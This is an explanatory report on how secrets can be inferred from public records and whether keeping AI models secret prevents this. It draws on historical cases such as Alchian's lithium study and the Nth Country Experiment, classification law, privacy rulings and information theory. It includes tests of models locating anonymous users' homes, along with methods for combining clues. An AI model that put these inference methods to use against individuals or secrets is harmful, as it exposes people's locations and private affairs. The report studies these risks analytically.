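# Inferring secrets from public data, and whether keeping an AI model secret can hide them

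## The question and the argument in outline

Inference from public data means working out an unpublished fact from published ones. Intelligence services do this to foreign governments, and investors and competitors do it to companies, using filings, job adverts and conference talks to work out that a takeover is coming or that a company depends on one supplier. The separate items are usually harmless, but together they can reveal something sensitive, which is known as the mosaic effect. US secrecy rules allow for this through classification by compilation, under which an agency may classify a collection of unclassified items for what it reveals as a whole. Capable AI models can now combine such items cheaply, so anyone with something to hide needs to know whether keeping the model secret helps when the data it reads is public.

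### The lithium shares

In a well-known case from the early 1950s, the economist Armen Alchian worked out a secret about the hydrogen bomb from public data, without a computer. He was a consultant at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. The United States was developing the bomb, and RAND's economists wanted to know which metal it depended on, but their colleague Herman Kahn refused to say. At the library, Alchian used a government yearbook to find which firms produced each candidate metal, then asked a stockbroker for their share prices. The Lithium Corporation of America's shares had climbed while the others had hardly moved, and lithium was the right answer. Alchian circulated a memorandum called "The Stock Market Speaks", and within days the head of RAND told him that they had to suppress it.

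Nobody can check the memorandum. Daniel Benjamin, who edited Alchian's *Choice and cost under uncertainty* (2006), writes there that the original and all copies were confiscated and, as far as anyone can determine, destroyed. Alchian's two recollections are milder. He says in one that he put the paper away and in the other that he withdrew it.

The data survive. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, rebuilt the study from the US Bureau of Mines yearbook for 1954 and the daily prices in the *Wall Street Journal*. He excluded large companies such as DuPont and Westinghouse, because one metal could have little effect on their share prices, and followed four firms, one each for lithium, beryllium, thallium and thorium. Lithium Corporation's share price was $5.125 at the end of 1953 and $8.875 on 26 February 1954, the last trading day before Castle Bravo, the first American test of a hydrogen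 bomb with lithium fuel. By the end of 1954 it was $28.75, a gain of 461% for the year. The other three firms gained between 61% and 64%, and the Dow Jones index gained 43%.

Most of that rise came too late for Alchian to have used it. He remembered the share rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, and a memorandum written in January. In Newhard's prices, the share touched $3.50 in September and finished December at $5.125; it passed $13 only in late March, after the test. *Explosive returns* (Struby, 2024) checked newspapers from the months Alchian described and found a rise of more than 20% from the start of August, well short of the one he remembered. A simple statistical test finds the rise unusual from mid-November to mid-December. But the result weakens if the baseline period ends a month earlier, and it mostly disappears until late March if the baseline also includes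 the rest of 1954. Earnings may also explain the rise, since on 30 November the company reported nine-month earnings of 26 cents a share, against 3 cents a year before. The prices of late 1953 were therefore only weak evidence for lithium.

The press had also linked lithium to the hydrogen bomb. *Popular Science* speculated in 1952 that such bombs might use lithium, and on 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* called the metal "the key" to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb. Newhard lists both items in his timeline. If Alchian remembered the month correctly, a newspaper printed his conclusion within four weeks of his memorandum.

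### Five places for a secret

In this case, someone could have tried to keep five things secret: the data, the question, the method, the answer, and the confirmation that the answer was right.

The data could not be withdrawn, because the yearbook was in libraries and the prices were in the newspaper. To hide them, the government would have had to disguise its purchases from the start. Everybody knew that the country was building a hydrogen bomb, but it took some knowledge to ask which of a handful of metals the builders needed. Alchian insisted that he used no inside information, but he did have a shortlist, and in the recollections that Newhard quotes he never explains where it came from. The shortlist helped him a good deal, because he only had to compare four or five share prices instead of conducting an open-ended search.

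His method was new. Economists usually date the first "event study", a test of how share prices react to news, to 1969. But the method's novelty did not protect the secret, because the library work took him about ten minutes and a broker did the rest of the work.

RAND tried to infer the answer, which was all it could get. The confirmation stayed secret longest, and Kahn refused to give it. After the Bravo test dropped fallout on a Japanese fishing boat, the United States offered to send radiation specialists but would not disclose what the fallout contained, for fear that the Soviet Union would learn about the lithium. (The Soviets had tested a lithium device of their own the previous August.) Part of the confirmation did not exist before March 1954, since the bomb's designers could not be sure how well the fuel would work. Trying to keep an answer secret can also help confirm it, because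 someone ordered to withdraw a guess may infer that it was right.

Withholding an AI model keeps the method secret, but the data remain public and others can still ask the same question. In this report, "secrecy at the model layer" means trying to keep conclusions hidden by withholding the model.

### Models, weights and access

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. Training adjusts a great many numbers, called weights, until the continuations are good. The trained weights hold much of the training text's information about the world, along with ways of reasoning that the model can apply to documents that were not in that text. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission.

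Access therefore comes in degrees. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, though it may sell the model's answers to anyone. A restricted model is a closed model that only chosen users may query, or whose existence its developer does not disclose. A developer can release the same underlying model on more than one set of terms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic also keeps some models for internal use only. One is somewhat more capable than the earlier Mythos 5, according to the newsletter thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

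An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. Given a web search tool, it can send a query, read the results and decide what to look up next. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a test in which testers asked models to find where anonymised social media users lived. One user had posted a memorial to a grandmother that included her surname. Two models searched surname or genealogy records and found the family's metropolitan area, but their answers were still 87 to 95 km from the user's home.

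### Reaching a fact and repeating one

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, distinguish three ways a model can produce a private fact. In memorisation, the model acts as a data store and repeats something from its training text. In retrieval, it acts as a search engine and finds a statement that is already online. Their example is an agent that found the name of somebody's cat, the kind of detail that password-recovery questions ask for, in a comment in a web page's code. In inference, the model deduces something that no source states. Of the 1,322 papers on AI and privacy that they reviewed, 92% dealt with memorisation or with protecting users' chats from direct exposure, so most of this research has not been about inference.

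The difference matters for secrecy because the remedies differ. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) notes that memorisation can reveal only what was in the training data. A developer can filter those data, and a website can delete the page with the cat. When a model infers a secret, the secret's owner has no single statement to remove.

A test must be designed carefully to tell the routes apart. The posts in the home-finding study came from a collection that had been public since 2010, so a model might have remembered it. Anthropic's testers therefore gave each model the pseudonyms of 185 users without their posts, and no model did better than always guessing New York. To prevent models from looking up the answers, a monitor blocked any search that contained a pseudonym or a verbatim stretch of a post. Even with these controls, inference in the strict sense accounted for the smaller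 part of the success. At least one model reliably placed 135 users within a kilometre of home. Of these, 95 had mentioned a street, a venue, a campus building or something similar, while 17 had revealed their location only through clues such as dialect, local television and sports teams. The testers attributed the other 23 mostly to luck.

Stealing secrets is different from inferring them from public data, but the two are hard to separate in practice. Klein (2024), in *AI and Declassification*, considers how a rival state might use models to guess the redacted text in documents that the US government has released. Klein, who used to chair the federal board that oversees privacy in counterterrorism programmes, lists official releases and open-source studies as likely inputs, along with the files that Edward Snowden took and whatever spies and hackers have stolen since. If a rival trains a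 model on stolen files and then uses it on public ones, its conclusions depend partly on theft, so the rival's success is weak evidence of how much the public record reveals by itself.

### The argument and where it could fail

The case against secrecy at the model layer has three premises, and a fourth that is meant to follow from them:

1. The public record largely determines the conclusion.
2. A capable model can get from the record to the conclusion.
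3. Others have such a model, or soon will.
4. So withholding one model delays the conclusion and does not hide it.

The first claim is about the record, whoever reads it, and it is false wherever the record has no evidence for an answer or fits several answers equally well, which may be common. In *Reading Is Not Leaking*, Al Ameen (2026) wrote 128 questions about the private affairs of sixteen invented firms and gave the firms' public documents to six readers, four of them language models. No reader ever answered 56 of the questions correctly, and always guessing the most common answer would have earned most of every reader's score. Al Ameen therefore separates two quantities that earlier tests had combined. The leakage rate is the share of private questions whose answers the record supports, and reading accuracy is the share of those supported answers that a given reader recovers. A better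 model can raise reading accuracy but not the leakage rate. The 56 failures are evidence against the assumption that a clever enough reader could infer everything from public data. They don't prove that the record lacked the answers, since all six readers may have missed something, and invented firms may also leak differently from real ones.

Where the record does support an answer, the remaining doubt is whether a model can find it. Premise two fails if models mostly recall or guess, or if they produce so many plausible answers that nobody can pick the right one. Klein expects most of a model's guesses about redacted text to be wrong but thinks the exercise worthwhile, because an analyst can discard the bad ones and a few good ones justify the effort. Reducing the effort of analysis may be the larger part of what models change. Anthropic argues that much of what protects people and facilities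 from being found is "not secrecy so much as cost", because the data were available but analysts were expensive. In one of its tests, on simulated social media accounts, a model took about 11 minutes to assess a body of text that a person would need two and a half hours just to read. A secret that has survived only because nobody could spare the hours is therefore at risk even if the model is no cleverer than the analyst.

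Premise three would be false if one developer held a long lead, or if the ability depended on something not contained in the model's weights, such as a private database. Open-weight models so far trail the best closed ones, by a margin that depends on the task. On the home-finding test, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China, had a median error of 26.4 km, fairly close to the 20.1 km of Anthropic's best model. The gap was wide on writing flight software for simulated drones. Anthropic concludes that the gap "should not be mistaken for safety". It sells closed models and favours limits on China's access to chips, so it has reasons to stress how close other models are, though its scores are public and others can dispute them. The premise is also stricter than it needs to be, because another party with an analyst as capable as Alchian could infer the secret without a model.

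Even if the first three claims hold, the fourth needs further support, because a delay can be as good as concealment. A company planning a takeover, for example, needs secrecy only for the weeks before the announcement. Withholding a model provides a head start, which is the time between one party reaching a conclusion and its rediscovery, when someone else first reaches it independently. The holder may be able to use that time to make the conclusion harmless. A forum post, *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, interprets Anthropic's decision to offer Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners as providing such a head start, letting them find and repair flaws in their own software before comparable models became generally available, which the post expected to happen before long.

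Unlike software, a document that is already public can't be repaired, and copies of it will still exist when more capable models arrive. Klein compares this to encryption, which has to protect today's secrets from future computers. In the same way, a release that looks safe this year also has to be safe against next year's models. For a secret of this kind, the head start runs out while the secret still matters, and premise four holds in full.

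## Secrets worked out from public sources before AI, and the law that followed

Alchian did his lithium study on his own initiative. In two better documented cases, US agencies paid people to work out American secrets from published sources, to find out how much a foreign reader could learn.

### The Yale Report

In 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates was trying to predict how the Soviet Union would act, which depended partly on what Soviet leaders knew about American forces. The office's director, William Langer, proposed that outsiders with no access to classified material should write the estimate a Soviet analyst might write. William Dunham, a Yale historian, recruited 15 people from the history department and six other departments, including classics and English. They used only unclassified printed sources. By 1 September they had spent 99 person-weeks and written 627 pages.

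Sherman Kent describes the result from inside the office in *The Yale Report*, which the CIA released only in 1994. The group listed the locations of 251 army units, assigned the major ships to their fleets and described the performance of the services' aircraft. It correctly identified one naval air unit as the first that could deliver an atomic bomb, a fact the Navy had classified. After skimming the conclusions, Kent guessed that the report was about 90% correct. President Truman soon told reporters that newspapers and "slick magazines" had revealed 95% of the country's secret information. His claim was probably a garbled version of Kent's guess.

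The group found most of this material already stated and did not need to infer it. Officials had declassified nearly all of it at some point, formally or by talking about it, and the armed services' releases were a richer source than the press. The estimate of the nuclear stockpile, however, was an inference, and it was wrong. A physicist who had not worked on the bomb put the stockpile at between 600 and 2,400 weapons, most likely about 1,500. Some twenty years later, an officer who knew the true number told Kent that this was too high and that the physicist could have avoided the mistake. The physicist had missed two published items, one in the Atomic Energy Commission's reports to Congress and one in a Canadian report on a Soviet spy ring. The second item had become public because of a spy's theft. Kent writes that with both items and more expertise, an analyst could have worked out the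 number very closely.

The record was less helpful on other questions. Langer's office also commissioned a study of how the Soviet Union would judge American intentions, but Kent calls the study a disappointment. Not every country left such a record. In a 1948 exercise on Soviet biological and chemical weapons, American and British intelligence together could report only that they knew almost nothing.

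On 24 September 1951, Truman signed an order tightening the protection of military information. He told reporters he had waited for the Yale survey before signing. Kent thinks the order made little visible difference and that the group could have written the same report under it. The order did not stop senior officials from telling Congress and the public what they chose.

### The Nth Country Experiment

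In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California asked physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from open literature, because officials worried about an unknown next nuclear power, the "Nth country". Two began the work and a third joined later. The National Security Archive (2025), which published the surviving documents, reports that they finished a design at the end of 1966, after three person-years of work. In April 1967 the laboratory assessed the design on paper in a "hypothetical test". The designers learned only after their last briefing that the device would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

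The laboratory tried to stop its own experts from helping by accident. The designers could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. But they worked inside a weapons laboratory and used its computers, and they listed "possible security leaks" that they had noticed both there and in print. Censors have removed that list, so outsiders can't judge how much the leaks helped.

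The designers were also unusually able. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, suggested that they could not, and said these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, the three designers knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

Nobody built anything in the Nth Country Experiment, and Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) objects to headlines that suggested otherwise, since a country would still have to produce the nuclear material and assemble the device safely. The experiment's own estimate for a plant to produce the material was about $60 million and several hundred staff. Even so, Fulton thought the results had fairly serious implications for arms control, as he wrote in *Briefing on Nth Country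 Study*, a State Department memorandum inviting colleagues to a briefing. If a library can supply much of the design, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons depends more on controlling the material.

The laboratory treated the work as secret as soon as the physicists wrote it down. Officials allowed only the facts that the designers had used unclassified sources and had succeeded to circulate freely. When the Department of Energy later released parts of the report, its reviewers withheld even the bibliography. Every item in it was unclassified, but a reader could have learned from the list which publications mattered, much as Alchian learned from his shortlist which metals to compare.

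### A student and a magazine

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, wrote a term paper on how a terrorist group might design a crude plutonium bomb. He worked alone for a few months, mainly from declassified government documents that he bought cheaply. His supervisor, the physicist Freeman Dyson, had agreed not to give him any secret information. Dyson wrote in *Disturbing the Universe* (1979) that he was frightened by how easily a student of twenty had collected the material. The case is good evidence that the material was easy to collect, but weaker evidence that the design was sound, since Phillips built nothing. Much of the familiar story also comes from his own memoir.

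Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot with little scientific training, set out to explain how the hydrogen bomb works. He spent about six months reading published material, touring weapons plants and interviewing scientists. The interviews gave him information that wasn't in print and let him test his guesses on people who knew the answer, which Livermore's rule about writing had kept its physicists from doing.

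When the magazine *The Progressive* prepared to print Morland's article in 1979, the government sued. In *United States v. Progressive*, the government's lawyers accepted that some of the information was already public, but argued that the government may still suppress public information once somebody has combined it into something dangerous. Judge Robert Warren barred publication in March. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop a bomb faster, though he did not regard it as a guide to building one.

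The ban lasted six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter setting out similar ideas by Charles Hansen, a programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, and the government dropped the case. Hansen had followed the dispute, so he did not reach those ideas entirely independently. Morland also had to print corrections to his article, so the conclusion the government had gone to court over was partly wrong. The appeals court never decided whether the government may suppress a conclusion a private citizen drew from public sources.

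### Born secret

The government's case against the magazine rested on the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress first passed in 1946 and replaced in 1954. The Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on the production of nuclear material and its use to generate energy, unless officials have removed the data from the category. An idea about weapon design is secret as soon as anyone has it, even if no official has classified it, so lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". The Livermore physicists needed high-level clearances to know their own results, because the rule applied to whatever they worked out from their library reading, as the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) explains.

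For most other secrets, a presidential order sets the rules. An official has to decide to classify the information, and can do so only if the government owns, produced, commissioned or controls it. A private citizen's deduction about troop movements therefore isn't classified, however accurate it is.

### Classification by compilation

Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, contains the current rule on compilations. An agency may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the ordinary standard for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. The wording matches the previous order's, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes in a criticism of the policy. The 2009 order was still in force in August 2026, when *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort"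 for Declassification Decisions* (2026) described it as defining the classification rules. That paper comes from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government, and ISOO's director mentions no replacement or amendment in it.

Under this test, a collection can qualify if no single item reveals the secret, even when every item is in a public library and anyone could assemble the collection. The argument for classifying it is that most people will not assemble it.

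Experts have disputed the rule for decades. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, one of the sites of the nuclear weapons programme, criticised it in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991), under an earlier order that did not mention compilations explicitly. He argued that if officials leave every item unprotected, an adversary can collect and compile the items independently, so classifying the compilation costs money without keeping it secret. He also argued that staff who see officials classify what anyone can find will take the whole system less seriously.

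Quist separates two kinds of compilation. Clerical staff can make the first kind, such as a table of road distances between towns, because it adds nothing to the sources, and Quist would never classify it. The second kind needs an expert to select the reliable items or comment on them. He would classify this kind if what the expert added is secret, either in itself or in association with the rest, which is the test he would apply to any document.

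Quist bases this on a Department of Energy principle that officials must not divide classified information into parts that are all unclassified. So when a collection of unclassified items reveals a secret, he thinks someone should have classified at least one of them. His example is the Defense Department's research reports, whose unclassified titles could reveal the direction of secret research if someone listed enough of them. He thinks the department should have classified some of the titles, because classifying the list would not stop an adversary from making another.

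Another of his arguments is weaker because it assumes the point in dispute, that the damage from releasing a set of items is the sum of the damage from each. He reasons that releasing one unclassified item does no damage, so releasing any number of them does none either. People who support classification by compilation think that the combination does harm that no item does alone.

The Defense Department took that view. It accepted that officials should not normally classify collections of unclassified items, but allowed exceptions when the combination provided an "added factor". Quist suspects that the department's practice of marking each paragraph separately made the exception necessary, because an official who judges paragraphs one at a time can overlook what they reveal together.

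Neither approach provides a rule for where to draw the line. Quist cites a puzzle in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified, and someone has to decide whether to classify a list of 23, or of 499. His preferred remedy would mean classifying some of the individual locations. That works only for information the government controls, so it would not have helped with lithium, where the revealing item was a share price in a newspaper.

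In July 2008 the Navy nevertheless moved towards classifying more compilations, telling its classifiers to consider them because of the volume of data on its networks and websites. The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns against excessive secrecy, warned that the rule is easy to misuse because it involves more subjective judgement than ordinary classification.

### The mosaic theory in court

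The same dispute reaches judges when someone requests government records. Under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, anyone may request federal records, and an agency that refuses must rely on one of the Act's exemptions. Agencies often argue that a harmless-looking item would help an adversary who already holds other pieces, an argument known as the mosaic theory.

The best known statement of the mosaic theory comes from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), in which opponents of the Vietnam War sued over government surveillance. The appeals court described modern intelligence gathering as "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work, and gave computers as the reason. The case was about the government's privilege to keep state secrets out of a lawsuit, but judges later applied its reasoning to disputes over records. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the requesters wanted the names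 of researchers and institutions involved in MKULTRA, the CIA's programme of experiments on controlling behaviour. The Supreme Court gave the agency wide discretion to withhold them, partly because small pieces of data can help a foreign intelligence service even when each looks unimportant.

Courts have ruled differently on whether the government can withhold unclassified titles when they appear in a list. In *Florence v. Department of Defense* (1976), a judge ordered the department to release the unclassified titles in an index of research reports, which in practice meant the whole index. In *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), another judge let the council withhold a list that included unclassified titles of policy studies, because the list was in date order and so showed what had worried the White House and when. He did not rule out a later request for the unclassified titles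 in scrambled order.

*Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982) shows how heavily a court can rely on an agency's own account of what is classified. A reporter asked for readiness ratings for all 168 of the Army's major combat units. Under an Army regulation, the rating of a single unit was unclassified. The trial judge pointed out that different people could request the ratings one by one, and ordered the Army to release them. The appeals court reversed the order, relying on statements from generals that the Army had always treated the information as classified and deferring to the Army's reading of its own rules. By then the Army had rewritten the regulation to classify single ratings too, which is the remedy Quist would have chosen.

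David Pozen criticised this deference in a 2005 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, "The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act". He accepts that the theory is basically sound, since intelligence services do combine small pieces of information, but objects that a requester can hardly disprove an agency's claim that some unnamed adversary might hold an unnamed piece that would complete the picture. The same reasoning would justify withholding almost anything. Pozen found that agencies had used the theory more aggressively after the attacks of September 2001, and he wanted judges to examine such claims more closely.

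The government responds that judges and requesters see too little to assess the risk. An appeals court accepted this in *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a case about a former CIA officer's writing, observing that an item that seems trivial to an outsider may matter greatly to someone with a broader view. A full public explanation could also give away the secret. An agency can explain itself to a judge in private, but the requester then has no chance to reply. Agencies do know more, but a rule that lets only the agency assess the evidence gives it little reason to limit its claims.

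Capable models could make some of these claims easier to test. An agency could give a model the public record with and without the requested item and check whether the item helps it infer the secret. A clear improvement would support the agency's claim, but a lack of improvement would be only weak evidence against it, because an adversary may have private information or a better model.

### When a model does the compiling

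The classification rules assume that a person or an office compiles the information. If an intelligence analyst gives public documents to a model, the answer belongs to the government, and an agency can classify it. The executive order does not apply if a private user gets the same answer by giving the same documents to an open-weight model. The model has no legal standing in either case, and whether the order applies depends on who the user works for. Classifying the government's copy of a conclusion therefore does not stop anyone else from reaching it.

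Quist notes that Restricted Data is the exception because the government doesn't have to own or control it, so on a literal reading a private user's model could produce secret information about weapons that no official has seen. The user might not know enough physics to recognise it. Quist also considered it generally futile to classify such information if the government can't control its spread. Control would be very hard with a model whose weights anyone can download.

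Quist distinguished clerical from expert compilation partly by who could do the work. Models also blur that distinction, because they can select and interpret sources as an expert would, at a cost closer to a clerk's. If the distinction depends on what the compiler adds, a model's analysis counts as expert, and an agency could classify its own copy of that analysis. But the reason to classify it weakens as more people can buy the same expertise.

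Quist rejected a separate rule that would have protected compilations simply because they take a lot of work. Officials do sometimes classify scientific data so that an adversary has to spend its own resources repeating the research, and he mentions a guideline from the wartime bomb project that set the threshold at 15 person-years. The Yale group used about two person-years and the Livermore physicists three, so both projects fell far below that threshold even without AI. As such research takes less effort, this kind of secrecy places less of a burden on an adversary.

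Quist advised officials to assume that every reader is highly qualified and knows all the related unclassified information. No human reader in 1991 met that description, but a capable model with a search tool comes closer. An official who had followed the advice strictly would therefore have less to change now.

### Collecting data and drawing conclusions from it

Privacy law deals with the reverse problem, in which the government infers private citizens' secrets. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of a customer's location records, because such records reveal so much about a person's life. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, a 2026 analysis from the Brennan Center, a civil-liberties institute, the Court extended this reasoning to location history covering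 even a short time in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. The Court noted that such data could show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally.

The Court was therefore concerned with what the government could infer, but the warrant requirement it imposed applies when the government compels a company to hand over data. Agencies say they can buy similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant. According to the analysis, language models then make it much easier to infer people's politics and associations from that data, including from text that never mentions them. Earlier tools mostly linked records through a shared name or telephone number. The analysis also warns that models can be confidently wrong, so a bad inference could put an innocent person on a watchlist.

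The existing rules do little about this stage. A 2024 framework for purchased data lets each agency decide what counts as sensitive. In June 2026 President Trump replaced the previous administration's rules on AI in national security with a new memorandum. It requires respect for civil liberties but, according to Just Security, does not explain how agencies should ensure it. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped agencies from buying some kinds of data without a warrant, but the Senate did not pass it.

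The rules for intelligence agencies also depend on when an agency collects information. Executive Order 12333, first issued in 1981, governs how these agencies handle information about Americans. Once an agency receives such information, there are limits on how long it may keep it and who may search or see it. In *The Collection Fallacy*, a 2026 comment, Yale law student Feldman argues that these limits make sense for records in a database but not for a model's weights. An agency that has to delete one document it used to train a model may have to discard the whole model, because nobody can reliably remove a single document's influence from the weights.

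Under November 2024 guidance from the Director of National Intelligence, an agency that buys a finished model is not treated as collecting its training data, provided it can't access those data in their original form. If the agency trains the model further on protected information, the existing limits apply, and rules on database searches may also cover the questions staff ask the model. Feldman thinks this pushes agencies towards commercial models they can't inspect. More importantly for inference, two models could reach the same conclusion about the same person but be subject to different rules because they were trained differently.

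Feldman proposes that the rules should depend on what a user can see, and that models which demonstrably do not memorise or disclose personal records should get lighter treatment. Rules based on outputs would come closer to covering inference, but the safeguards he describes are designed mainly to stop a model from repeating its training data. A model that passes a test for memorised medical records could still infer a person's illness from a list of purchases.

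## The mathematics of what a public record gives away

Judges and classification officers have mostly had to estimate how much a collection of documents reveals. Information theory, which the engineer Claude Shannon founded in 1948, sets a limit on how much any reader, human or machine, can learn from the documents. This limit is relevant to the case against keeping AI models secret, whose first premise is that the public record largely determines the conclusion.

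### The data processing inequality

Shannon measured uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among four equally likely answers has two. The mutual information between a secret S and a public record R, written I(S; R), is the average number of bits by which R reduces an ideal reader's uncertainty about S. If Alchian had started with four equally likely metals, and the library had let him rule out two but not tell the other two apart, the record would have held one bit about the secret and left one bit of uncertainty.

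Let O be anything a reader computes from R, such as a model's answer to a question. According to the data processing inequality,

I(S; O) ≤ I(S; R)

Processing a record cannot add information about the secret. If the record leaves two possible metals, even a perfect model could only guess between them, and it would be right half the time.

The reader computed the output O from the record R, so R and O together hold no more information about the secret S than R does alone, and I(S; R, O) = I(S; R). I(S; R, O) also equals I(S; O) plus whatever R adds about S for someone who already has O. That addition can't be negative, so I(S; O) is no larger than I(S; R). The two are equal when O keeps everything in R that bears on S.

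R has to include everything the reader draws on. For a language model, that means its training text, the documents it is given and any pages it finds by searching. If the developer also trained it on private data, the inequality applies to the larger collection, and the model may reveal things that are not in the public record. Talking to someone who knows the answer also enlarges R, as in Morland's interviews.

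The inequality limits information, but a reader can still guess right by luck. Someone who answers "lithium" to every question about bomb fuel will be right whenever the fuel is lithium, though the answer carries no information. Mutual information is also an average over all the values the secret might have had, so a record that reveals little on average can still give away one unusual secret completely.

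The essay *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) applies the same idea to superintelligence. Some questions are "data-limited" because nobody measured the relevant facts, the evidence is gone, or several histories would have left the same traces. A superintelligence could infer more from the traces than people can, but it could not recover information that no longer exists. Other questions need only more computation or a better method. The essay adds that people often can't tell in advance which kind of question they face.

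### Usable information

Shannon's measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with the example of an encrypted message intercepted from an opponent. Unlimited computation could decrypt the message, so in principle it reveals the opponent's plans, but a real eavesdropper learns almost nothing from it.

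They therefore measure information relative to a set of prediction methods, V, which represents what a particular reader can do. Each method takes the record, or nothing at all, and assigns a probability to every possible value of the secret. The penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. A reader who gave the truth a probability of one half loses one bit, and a reader who gave it one in a thousand loses about ten. H_V(S | R) is the lowest average penalty that any method in V can achieve with the record, and H_V(S) is the lowest without it. The usable information is the difference:

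I_V(R → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | R)

If V contains every possible method, this equals Shannon's mutual information.

Suppose the secret is whether a company will close a factory, both answers are equally likely, and a filing in Finnish gives the answer. The filing holds one bit of information about the secret. A reader who knows no Finnish can only give each answer a probability of 50%, and so can use none of that information. A reader with weak Finnish who always gives the true answer a probability of 90% has an average penalty of 0.15 bits, and so can use 0.85 bits. A published translation would let the first reader use the information too, although it would add nothing that wasn't already in the filing.

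Xu and colleagues prove that a stronger reader, meaning one with a larger set of methods, is never left more uncertain by the same record, because the larger set includes every method in the smaller one. The record may still reduce a stronger reader's uncertainty by less, since that reader may also guess better without it.

The data processing inequality is a theorem about Shannon's mutual information. As the translation shows, it does not hold for usable information, which is a different quantity. Xu and colleagues write that computation creates information "in violation of" the inequality, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) still calls this a violation. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains more carefully that processing only makes existing information easier to use.

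Like the translation, the withheld Livermore bibliography would have made the same library easier for weaker physicists to use. It might also have added information in Shannon's sense, if hints picked up inside the laboratory influenced what the designers chose to read.

Withholding a model limits the methods available to outsiders, but it does not change the record, so the mutual information I(S; R) between the secret and the record stays the same. Anyone with comparable methods can still infer from the record whatever the model could have inferred. Keeping the weights private while publishing the model's conclusions does not help either, because those conclusions are the most usable summary of what the record reveals.

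Limits on computation can protect a secret even when the public record fully determines it, as they do in encryption. Cryptographers rely on functions that are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, hard to reverse. Nobody has comparable grounds for believing that a company's filings and job adverts are hard to combine.

Usable information also has the practical advantage that researchers can estimate it from examples. Xu and colleagues show that, for many kinds of method, the error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. But the estimate requires many comparable cases with known answers, and the owner of a single secret has only one case. *Data Checklist* adds that training a neural network may not find the best method available to it, so a test can underestimate what readers using that kind of network could do. A record can also mislead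 a model. The version of the measure for single cases can be negative, which according to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* means that the model would have predicted better by ignoring its input.

### Combining clues

Bayes's rule shows how harmless items add up in a particular case, which mutual information does not. For each clue, the rule multiplies the odds in favour of a conclusion by the ratio of the clue's probability if the conclusion is true to its probability if the conclusion is false.

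Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a company is about to buy a particular rival, or odds of 1 to 999. The analyst finds ten clues, such as a job advert, a cancelled conference talk and a new office lease, each three times as likely if the purchase is coming as if it isn't. If the clues are independent, each one triples the odds.

| Independent clues | Odds in favour | Probability |
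|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3 to 999 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 81 to 999 | 7.5% |
| 6 | 729 to 999 | 42% |
| 7 | 2,187 to 999 | 69% |
| 10 | 59,049 to 999 | 98% |

All ten clues are equally strong, but the first raises the probability by a fifth of a percentage point and the seventh by about 26 points. An official who started from a probability of 1 in 1,000 and reviewed any one clue alone would reasonably approve its release. This is also a reply to Quist's argument that a set of harmless items must be harmless. Each clue has an effect too small to notice by itself, but the effects multiply.

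This result assumes that the ten items are independent. If they all repeat one source, such as a rumour that ten websites copied, they count as a single clue and the probability is only 0.3%. With two original sources, it would be 0.9%. A reader who mistakes the copies for independent evidence will be 98% confident in either case. Al Ameen's program, which reads public documents, is designed to avoid this error by counting republished copies of an announcement as one source.

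Real clues often fall between the two cases. If investors bought lithium shares because they had read speculation about lithium in the press, the share price and the articles were partly the same evidence. Selection causes a similar error. An analyst who looks through thousands of items and keeps the ten that fit has weaker evidence than the table suggests, because some items would fit by chance and each equally strong clue pointing the other way cancels one of the ten. A more capable reader may notice that the sources overlap and therefore be less confident than a weaker reader.

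### Separating the record from the reader

Researchers usually test inference by asking a model questions and counting the correct answers. Al Ameen argues that this score mixes three things, and separates them as follows:

accuracy = leakage rate × reading accuracy + lucky guesses

The leakage rate depends only on the record, while reading accuracy also depends on the reader. Lucky guesses are the share of all questions that are unsupported but answered correctly.

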